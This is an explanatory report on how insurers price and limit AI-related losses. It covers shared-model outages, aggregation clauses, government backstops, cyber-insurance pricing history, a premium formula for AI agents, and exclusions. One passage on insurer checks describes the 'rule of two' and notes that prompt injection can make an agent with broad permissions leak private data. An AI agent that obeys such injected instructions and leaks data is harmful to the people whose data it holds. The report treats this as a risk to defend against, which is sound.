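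CyberCube thought this might be the largest single insured loss in the history of cyber insurance, but it amounted to only about 3% to 10% of a year's cyber premiums. The Casualty Actuarial Society warns that several smaller events in one year could matter to insurers even if none does alone. In October 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud service affected over 70,000 organizations and caused insured losses estimated at $38 million to $581 million. A Microsoft cloud service failed nine days later.

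The CrowdStrike outage is a good guide to an outage at a model provider but not to a defect in a model, because a crashed computer stops working, while a defective model may keep giving customers wrong answers. Waiting periods would not protect insurers from claims over those answers, because they apply to claims for lost business.

### Scenarios, exclusions and aggregation clauses

Insurers have no record of a large accumulated AI loss, so they have to start from catastrophe scenarios. Suppose a hypothetical insurer with 1,000 policies imagines a bad update that goes unnoticed for five days. It estimates that 40% of its customers use the model, that 30% of those would have an insured loss, and that the average payment would be $600,000:

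1,000 × 40% × 30% × $600,000 = $72 million

The insurer can compare this estimate with its capital, then vary the inputs. Customers can report which models they use, but the 30% is much harder to estimate. The calculation doesn't give the probability of the update. Trout and colleagues want scenarios to include one-in-100-year or one-in-250-year losses, but nobody can yet check the judgments about frequency that these require. Even for cloud outages, which insurers have studied for longer, Lloyd's of London estimated in 2017 that an extreme case could cost between $15 billion and $121 billion worldwide.

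An insurer can also exclude losses caused by the failure of an upstream model. In the portfolio of 1,000 companies, this would reduce the one-in-200-year loss from about $1 billion to $12 million, but the companies would carry that half of their risk themselves. The exclusion is also hard to apply, because a wrong refund could come from the provider's model or the deployer's instructions, and without detailed logs nobody may be able to tell which. If the exclusion covers any hallucination by the underlying model, as Trout and colleagues suggest it might, it could remove much of the protection that a company with a chatbot wanted.

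Aggregation clauses determine which losses count as one. Suppose a software company's policy has a $100,000 deductible and a $5 million limit for each loss, and one bad dataset causes losses to 100 of its customers:

| Hypothetical loss per customer | Insurer pays if there are 100 losses | Insurer pays if there is one loss |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Nothing | $4.9 million |
| $200,000 | $10 million | $5 million |

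The same wording can therefore favor either the insurer or the policyholder. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies should state whether similar hallucinations traced to one dataset count as a single loss.

An aggregation clause in one customer's policy doesn't limit what the insurer pays across all its customers. To limit that total, the insurer needs reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, or some other way to share it. Leung and colleagues examined public material on 26 insurance products and exclusions and found none that covers AI losses building up across many customers.

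### Government backstops

For a few kinds of risk, governments have agreed to pay part of the largest losses. The US did this for nuclear accidents in 1957 and terrorism in 2002, and Britain created a terrorism pool in 1993 after bombings in London. CSIS recommends preparing a similar backstop for AI catastrophes, with layers modeled on the nuclear program. It cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues in which private insurance or the companies' own funds would cover roughly the first $500 million. A pool funded by the AI industry would pay the next layer, up to the low tens of billions, and the government would pay only for losses above that. If the pool held $20 billion, a $30 billion catastrophe would cost the government $9.5 billion.

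The law would have to define an AI catastrophe. Nuclear accidents are fairly easy to define, because the US has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator. AI catastrophes are harder to define, because a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies in unrelated industries. CSIS wants Congress to specify the type of failure, the minimum total loss and who certifies the event. It cites the drug company Merck's $1.4 billion dispute with insurers over whether a war exclusion applied to the 2017 NotPetya attack, which they settled only in January 2024.

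A government backstop gives companies and insurers less reason to avoid depending on one provider, because the government would bear the largest losses. CSIS's argument that a backstop would cost nothing if it never paid out doesn't account for this effect. Requiring the industry to pay first reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Leung and colleagues expect companies to start by arranging second suppliers and negotiating protection from model providers. Insurers might later sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified event occurs, but nobody has agreed on a suitable event for AI. The length of an outage, for example, may not track what insurers have to pay. Leung and colleagues expect a government backstop to come last, because no AI catastrophe has yet created the political pressure for one.

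### One company's budget

A company in the hypothetical portfolio can estimate its own losses without knowing how many other companies use the same model. It has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, whether or not the other 999 lose money on the same day, so its expected annual loss is $10,000 and its loss exceedance curve is the same in both versions of the portfolio. It still has to include shared failures when it estimates that 1%. The insurer does need to know how many companies use the same model, because it pays for all their losses.

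If a company's chatbot, maintenance agent and main supplier all use one model, they can fail together. Adding up three separate loss estimates as if they were independent gives the right average but understates losses in the worst year. A backup model is also less useful if its provider can't handle everyone who switches to it during an outage.

Insurance is the other exception. If the company's policy excludes upstream failures, the company keeps a 0.5% annual chance of a $1 million loss, which adds $5,000 a year to its expected uninsured costs. It probably can't recover much from the model provider. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that spent $20,000 on the model in that time could recover at most 2% of the loss.

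## How insurers price cyber and AI risk, and whether AI losses are insurable

A company that can recover little from its model provider may want to insure the loss instead. The insurer then has to set a price based on hardly any past AI claims. Cyber insurers also started with hardly any claims data, and they sold policies for years before they knew whether their prices were right.

### Pricing cyber risk before there were claims

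Insurers in the regulated part of the US market must file their policies and pricing formulas with the states. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examines 235 of these filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017. In 56 of them, the insurer explained how it set its prices.

Few of the insurers had useful claims data. One had received no claims in three years. Another borrowed ten years of loss trends from fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage money for others, because the policy limits were similar. A third took loss frequency from computer crime surveys and estimated severity partly from a 2003 business journal. Several looked at competitors' prices, a practice that insurance professionals told the researchers was common and appropriate. Copying a price makes sense if the competitor based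 it on claims data, but a price that began as a guess doesn't become more reliable when other insurers copy it.

The filings contained 69 different rate schedules, the tables and formulas that produce a premium. Nineteen used a flat rate. The researchers' slides, also titled *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, give an example in which the insurer assumed a 0.20% annual chance of a computer attack costing $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60 a year. The insurer wanted to keep 35% of the premium, so it divided the expected loss by 0.65 and charged $153, regardless of the customer's industry or security.

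For the other 50 schedules, insurers set a base rate by the company's size and multiplied it by a series of factors. In 39 of these, they also used answers to security questions. In one schedule on the slides, the base rate was $5,000 for companies with up to $100 million in assets and $45,000 for the largest, with up to $100 billion. Industry factors ran from 0.85 for accountants and farms to 1.20 for hospitals and schools. A company that had a written security policy and reviewed it every year got a factor of 0.80 to 0.90, while one that did neither got 1.10 to 1.20.

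Suppose a hospital with $200 million in assets buys coverage with a $5 million limit. Its base rate is $7,000, the factor for the limit is 2.987 and the industry factor is 1.20. Multiplying these by a security factor of 0.85 gives a premium of about $21,300, while a security factor of 1.15 raises it to about $28,900.

Every limit factor in that schedule equals the limit in millions of dollars raised to the power 0.68, so each doubling of the limit raises the price by 60%. The three decimal places in a factor such as 2.987 come from this formula, not directly from claims. If the factors reflected expected losses alone, they would imply a Pareto tail index of about 0.32. That is a far heavier tail than the index of 0.6 to 0.7 that Eling and coauthors estimated for cyber losses, but the insurer may have added a charge for the risk of large losses.

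### What ransomware claims corrected

Claims first corrected the level of prices, when insurers responded to the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021 by raising premiums.

Claims also changed what insurers required of their customers. In the questionnaires from the 2007–2017 filings, insurers seldom asked about two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Trout and colleagues now list it among the minimum controls cyber insurers agree on, and think requiring it earlier could have lessened the ransomware surge. Insurers also give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security.

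It is less clear whether insurers learned how much each control reduces risk. Romanosky (2022), in *The State of Cybersecurity and Opportunities for Cyber Insurance*, told a US government advisory council that insurers still didn't know which controls reduced risk most. He suggested combining customers' application answers with their later claims, which only insurers can do.

Trout and colleagues argue that the best insurers did learn. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurers, the gap in loss ratio between the best and worst quartiles widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, which they attribute to better selection and loss control. But sorting insurers by loss ratio guarantees a gap, and a 40% rise in every insurer's loss ratio would have widened it by the same amount. The evidence would be stronger if the same insurers stayed in the best quartile year after year.

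Cyber insurance prices were falling again in 2026. Warr, of the insurer Axa XL, told S&P Global that the market would respond if claims kept coming, and that any increases would depend on each customer's risk. This approach is more selective than the filed flat rates, but insurers would still raise prices only after claims arrived.

### A premium formula for AI agents

The formula that Trout and colleagues propose for AI agents has the same structure as the old cyber schedules:

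premium = severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading / (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss, where probability is the chance of a loss per unit of exposure. The system factor adjusts for the agent's design and safeguards, such as whether it needs approval before it acts. The sector factor adjusts for the industry, since the same mistake usually costs more in finance than in stock control. The accumulation loading pays for losses that hit many customers at once. Dividing by 1 minus the profit margin leaves the insurer that margin as a share of the premium, though in practice this share must also cover expenses.

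Consider a hypothetical company with one unit of exposure, a 2% chance of a loss in the year and a severity of $500,000. Its expected loss is $10,000. The insurer applies a system factor of 0.8, a sector factor of 1.2 and an accumulation loading of 1.3, which together raise this to $12,480. If 35% of the premium goes to expenses and profit, the premium is

$12,480 / 0.65 = $19,200

The table changes one input at a time. All the ranges are invented, but they are wider for inputs that have weaker evidence or could change more during the year.

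| Input | Hypothetical range | Premium | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5% to 8% | $4,800 to $76,800 | Tests of the system and very few claims |
| Severity | $250,000 to $1 million | $9,600 to $38,400 | Claims for similar losses without AI |
| Exposure | 1 to 2 units | $19,200 to $38,400 | Usage logs, if the company shares them |
| System factor | 0.7 to 1.0 | $16,800 to $24,000 | Mostly judgment |
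| Sector factor | 1.0 to 1.4 | $16,000 to $22,400 | Other kinds of insurance |
| Accumulation loading | 1.0 to 2.0 | $14,800 to $29,500 | Invented scenarios |
| Expenses and profit | 30% to 40% | $17,800 to $20,800 | The insurer's own accounts |

The range for probability could easily be wider. If the 2% comes from one loss in 50 company-years, the 95% range for the true rate runs from about 0.05% to 11% a year, and the premium from about $490 to $107,000. Credibility weighting would narrow this range only if the insurer had a reliable average for similar companies.

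Multiplying so many factors also makes it easy to count something twice. Trout and colleagues suggest estimating probability by testing the customer's own system, which normally includes its safeguards. If the insurer then applies a factor of 0.8 for those safeguards, it discounts for them twice. Without that factor, the hypothetical premium would be $24,000.

The accumulation loading is hard to defend as a simple multiplier. In the hypothetical portfolio of 1,000 companies with half their risk in common, the expected loss was about $10 million and the one-in-200-year loss about $1 billion. If investors want 8% a year on $1 billion of capital, premiums must cover about $80 million on top of the expected loss. That requires a loading of about 9, whereas a loading of 1.3 would raise only $3 million above the expected loss. An insurer with plenty of other business could use some of the same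 capital to back that business too, but it would still have a strong reason to exclude shared failures instead of pricing them.

The formula also leaves out the policy's limit and deductible, which the cyber schedules included. If every loss cost $500,000, a $100,000 deductible would cut the expected payment by 20%. If most losses were below $100,000 and a few were very large, the same deductible would remove most claims but a much smaller share of the total cost.

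### What companies can buy

AI insurance comes in two main forms. Liability insurance pays when somebody holds a company responsible for harm its AI caused. A performance guarantee pays when an AI system does worse than its seller promised. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has sold performance guarantees since 2018 under the name aiSure, which covers what the seller owes its customers if the system falls short.

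Armilla, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and Testudo sell liability insurance. All three are agencies that design and sell policies while other insurers carry the risk. Leung and colleagues list their products, along with the number of threats, out of 55, that each product's public description appears to cover:

| Product | What triggers payment | Published limit | Start | Threats covered |
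|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | Performance below the guaranteed level | Not given | 2018 | 12 |
| Armilla | Liability for an AI error | $25 million | April 2025 | 30 |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Liability for an agent's failure | $50 million | July 2025 | 44 |
| Testudo | AI liability | Not given | January 2026 | 22 |

Armilla also sells a product warranty that AI vendors can offer their customers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links its insurance to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. Some AI standards require quarterly tests, and an insurer that gets the results could use current data to reprice at renewal. Early cyber insurers couldn't do this because they relied on an annual questionnaire.

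Outsiders can't check how these companies set their prices in the way Romanosky and colleagues did for cyber insurance. Insurers at Lloyd's, the London market that backs several of the products, usually sell to US companies outside the regulated market, where they don't have to file rate schedules. Little information about claims is public either. Leung and colleagues record launch dates and limits but no payments. Trout and colleagues want regulators to make insurers report the number of AI policies, the premiums and the loss ratios, as US regulators already do for cyber insurance. A $50 million limit is evidence of how much risk insurers will accept, but outsiders can't judge whether insurers charge enough for that risk without such data.

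### Why a guarantee is easier to price

Suppose a vendor sells a program that reads invoices. It guarantees that the program will correctly read at least 96% of a random sample of 1,000 invoices at the end of the year, and promises to refund its $200,000 fee if the program doesn't. An insurer that is asked to cover the refund tests the program and finds that it is right 97% of the time. At that rate, the program should make about 30 errors in the sample, and the chance of more than 40, which would trigger the refund, is about 3%. The insurer's expected payment is therefore 3% of $200,000, or $6,000. If 35% of the premium goes to expenses and profit, the insurer charges about $9,200.

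The insurer can estimate the 97% precisely, because every invoice it tests has a right answer. The contract fixes the payment, so there is no severity distribution to estimate and no heavy tail. Both sides know within days of the test whether the insurer owes anything.

The main risk is drift, a decline in a model's performance because the material it handles has changed. If the program's true accuracy fell to 96%, the chance of a refund would rise to about 46% and the expected payment to about $92,000. A change of one percentage point in accuracy can therefore change the premium a lot. But the insurer can keep measuring accuracy during the year, and could require the vendor to fix the program if accuracy falls.

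To price liability cover, an insurer has to estimate how often the model gives wrong answers, how likely a wrong answer is to lead to a claim, and the size of court awards and legal fees.

The guarantee is easier to price because it doesn't cover most of what worries a deployer. If the program read 99% of invoices correctly but misread one and paid a supplier $2 million too much, the guarantee would pay nothing. Trout and colleagues expect guarantees to become a shrinking share of AI insurance.

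### Are AI losses uninsurable?

The case against insuring AI usually relies on Berliner's 1982 criteria for whether private insurers can cover a risk. Insurers need to estimate how often losses will happen, limit how much they could lose, and spread the cost over customers whose losses are independent. They also need to know enough about each customer and charge a premium that customers will pay. If AI losses don't meet these criteria, an insurer that covers them will eventually go bankrupt or stop covering them.

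Summaries of the insurability criteria differ. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, a think tank of insurance companies, used nine: randomness, maximum loss, average loss, frequency, information asymmetry, premiums, coverage limits, public policy and legality. Leung and colleagues count eight and condense them to six, including independence. The Geneva Association's table omits independence, although its text warns that AI losses may be correlated. Because the lists differ, the number of criteria AI fails means little. The Geneva Association sees the most serious problems in maximum loss, average loss and information asymmetry, but describes its ratings as subjective.

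The Geneva Association says that limited data and the varied uses of AI make the frequency of losses hard to estimate. It expects enough losses to learn from in the medium term and considers simulation promising until then. The cyber filings show that insurers can start selling coverage without a frequency estimate they trust, provided that they can raise prices later. Later increases help an insurer survive even if its first price was inaccurate.

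Leung and colleagues go further and rate hallucination as meeting all six of their criteria. They argue partly that pricing must be feasible because several insurers offer a price. This is circular, since an insurer can quote a price that turns out to be far too low. A better reason is that companies can test how often their systems hallucinate and record the consequences.

A related problem is that some losses are too predictable. Losses as regular as the hypothetical retailer's refunds are hardly worth insuring, and a deductible removes them from the policy. Customers seem not to mind. The Geneva Association's survey of businesses in six countries found that frequent minor failures did not increase demand for insurance.

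**Maximum loss.** A policy limit caps what an insurer pays for an AI failure, even one in a hospital or a bank that could cost more than a single insurer can afford. The average payment under the limit is therefore finite even when a heavy tail makes the average loss infinite, and the insurer can price the coverage if it has a reasonable estimate of the tail.

The customer still bears any loss above the policy's limit. Trout and colleagues say that current limits are ten to a hundred times too small for the largest deployments. So insurers can cover AI losses, contrary to this premise, but it is largely right that they will cover little of the largest ones.

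Most individual mistakes by chatbots and agents probably don't happen at many companies at once. The objection that AI losses aren't independent is much stronger for failures of a model that many companies share. Leung and colleagues judge that such failures meet neither the independence nor the bounded-loss condition for insurability. Insurers can exclude them and still cover individual mistakes.

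The Geneva Association also wants insured risks to be similar, so that one customer's losses help predict another's. This conflicts with the need for losses to be independent. When companies use the same model for the same task, their records are the most useful for predicting each other's losses, but they are also the most likely to have losses at the same time.

A company usually knows more about its AI system than its insurer does. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have an expected loss of $5,000 a year and the other half $25,000, and the insurer can't tell them apart. Ignoring expenses, it has to charge each of them $15,000 to break even. If the safer companies will pay no more than $10,000, they leave, and the insurer then has to charge the rest $25,000. Economists call this adverse selection. In the Geneva Association's survey, companies that had experienced severe AI failures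 wanted insurance more than others did, which may be a sign of it.

An insurer can check a company's risk by requiring audits and tests, and some important facts are visible in the system's configuration. Trout and colleagues recommend asking whether a company follows the "rule of two", under which an agent may do at most two of three things: read untrusted material, access private data, and communicate externally or make major changes. If an agent does all three, prompt injection can make it leak private data. An insurer can check the agent's permissions directly instead of relying on the company's answer.

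Insurers don't yet appear to check closely how well their customers manage AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed it adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing AI agents. The gap is large, although the surveys don't directly contradict each other because "mature" is a higher standard than "adequate".

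Testing also can't prevent moral hazard, in which a company takes less care because it has insurance. To address this, the insurer can have the company bear part of each loss and pay claims only if the company had its safeguards in place.

**Affordable premiums.** In the Geneva Association's survey, over 90% of businesses said they would value insurance for generative AI risks. More than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, though among the smallest firms the share was below 40%. The Association calls this willingness to pay surprisingly high and advises caution. For a company that spends $100,000 a year on insurance, 10% more is $10,000, about half the hypothetical premium of $19,200, which assumes a 2% chance of a loss. If uncertainty led the insurer to assume a 5% chance, the premium would be $48,000. Better frequency data could therefore make insurance more affordable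 even if losses stayed the same.

According to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), growth in cyber insurance has stalled even though premiums are falling and coverage is easier to get. Price is therefore not the only obstacle. Cyber insurers have made money while covering only a small share of cyber losses. The objections to AI insurance are similar to those raised against cyber insurance, so they are better reasons to expect a small market with low limits than no market.

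### Silent coverage and exclusions

Most coverage for AI losses comes from policies that were not written with AI in mind. Under silent AI coverage, an existing policy may pay for an AI loss because its wording neither includes nor excludes it. For example, if a lawyer files a citation that a chatbot invented, the firm's professional liability insurer may have to pay even though it didn't consider chatbots when it set the premium. Affirmative coverage explicitly includes AI losses.

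Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. They say many insurers don't know how exposed they are, so the figure can only be a rough estimate. Customers may be relying on this coverage without checking it. More than 60% of medium-sized and large firms in the Geneva Association's survey believed that their existing policies covered generative AI risks.

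Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks. Verisk, a data company that writes standard policy wording for US insurers, released optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, effective 1 January 2026. Some insurers wrote their own, such as W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, which applies to policies covering directors, professional errors and fiduciaries. State regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers filed, according to Trout and colleagues. That figure doesn't measure how many policies now contain an exclusion.

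Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements (additions to a policy) and exclusions, which gave 1,430 combinations. Three people independently classified each one from public material:

| Public position | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Covered explicitly | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
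| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No position | 969 | |

The table's selection favors explicit coverage, since 14 of the 26 items are AI products or endorsements and only six are ordinary policies with possible silent coverage. It also gives a startup's new policy the same weight as all standard cyber insurance. The table therefore doesn't show that policies cover about half of AI losses. For the same reasons, silent coverage can be 27.5% of the positions here and over 90% of the exposure in Trout and colleagues' estimate.

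Leung and colleagues relied on marketing material, and counted a threat as covered if a product page named it or used a broad enough phrase. They call the resulting count an upper bound. They were stricter with exclusions, and counted only three threats as excluded by Verisk's wording, although they expect the wording to exclude many more in practice. The study is most useful for showing which threats insurers say they cover. Eight products explicitly cover hallucination and nine cover copyright and other intellectual property claims, while none covers employees' unauthorized use of AI tools.

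### Rewriting policies for agents

Verisk defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses. The definition covers both a chatbot that drafts a letter and an agent that sends payments. Trout and colleagues consider it good enough for an exclusion, but think that insurance for agents may need to separate agents from chatbots because their risks differ so much.

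Some insurers are adding AI coverage to existing policies, while others are narrowing the wording of their cyber policies. Axa XL introduced a generative AI endorsement to its cyber insurance in October 2024, and Coalition has included one in its basic cyber policy since 2025. Apollo, an insurer at Lloyd's, offers liability insurance specifically for autonomous systems and agents. In March 2026, it announced a program with the broker Marsh to insure autonomous vehicles for Uber.

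A single loss may still involve several policies. If an attacker's email makes an AI agent give a customer harmful advice, the cyber insurer could attribute the loss to the advice, while the professional liability insurer could attribute it to the attack. Zhu therefore expects several kinds of policy to cover AI together, and wants those policies to state how insurers will divide a loss with more than one cause.

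### Unmeasurable or only unpriced

An insurer may exclude a risk that it can measure accurately because pricing it for each customer would cost too much. Suppose an insurer has 20,000 general liability policies and knows that AI will add exactly $50 a year to the expected loss on each, or $1 million in total. To charge each customer fairly, it would have to ask about their use of AI, which would cost $100 per policy, or $2 million. Excluding AI would be cheaper.

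Some insurers that cover architects and engineers have excluded AI-generated drawings and specifications, citing published hallucination rates of 20% to 33% and 58% to 88%. Leung and colleagues trace these rates to research on legal and general-purpose AI, so the rates may be a poor guide to errors in drawings. Still, excluding AI because its measured error rate seems too high is different from excluding it because the rate can't be measured.

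Leung and colleagues treat exclusions as decisions about which policies should cover a risk, and their catalog supports this. Axa XL sells AI coverage under its cyber policies, and analysts expect it and other large insurers to exclude generative AI from liability policies. Munich Re's head of AI insurance predicts that companies will want to buy the excluded coverage back. Munich Re would profit from that demand, but the same thing happened in cyber, where insurers removed silent coverage from other policies and sold it separately.

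Insurers sell AI policies, but this doesn't prove that their prices are right. An insurer can sell policies with low limits for several years before a bad year shows that it charged too little, and the oldest of the three liability products dates only from April 2025. Failures of a shared model are closer to unmeasurable because there is no large one on record.

The two explanations lead to different predictions for the next few years. If AI risks are mostly unpriced, insurers should again sell coverage for much of what they have excluded, and the price gap between careful and careless companies should widen. If the risks are unmeasurable, coverage limits should stay low, and insurers should respond to their first large losses by withdrawing coverage instead of repricing it.
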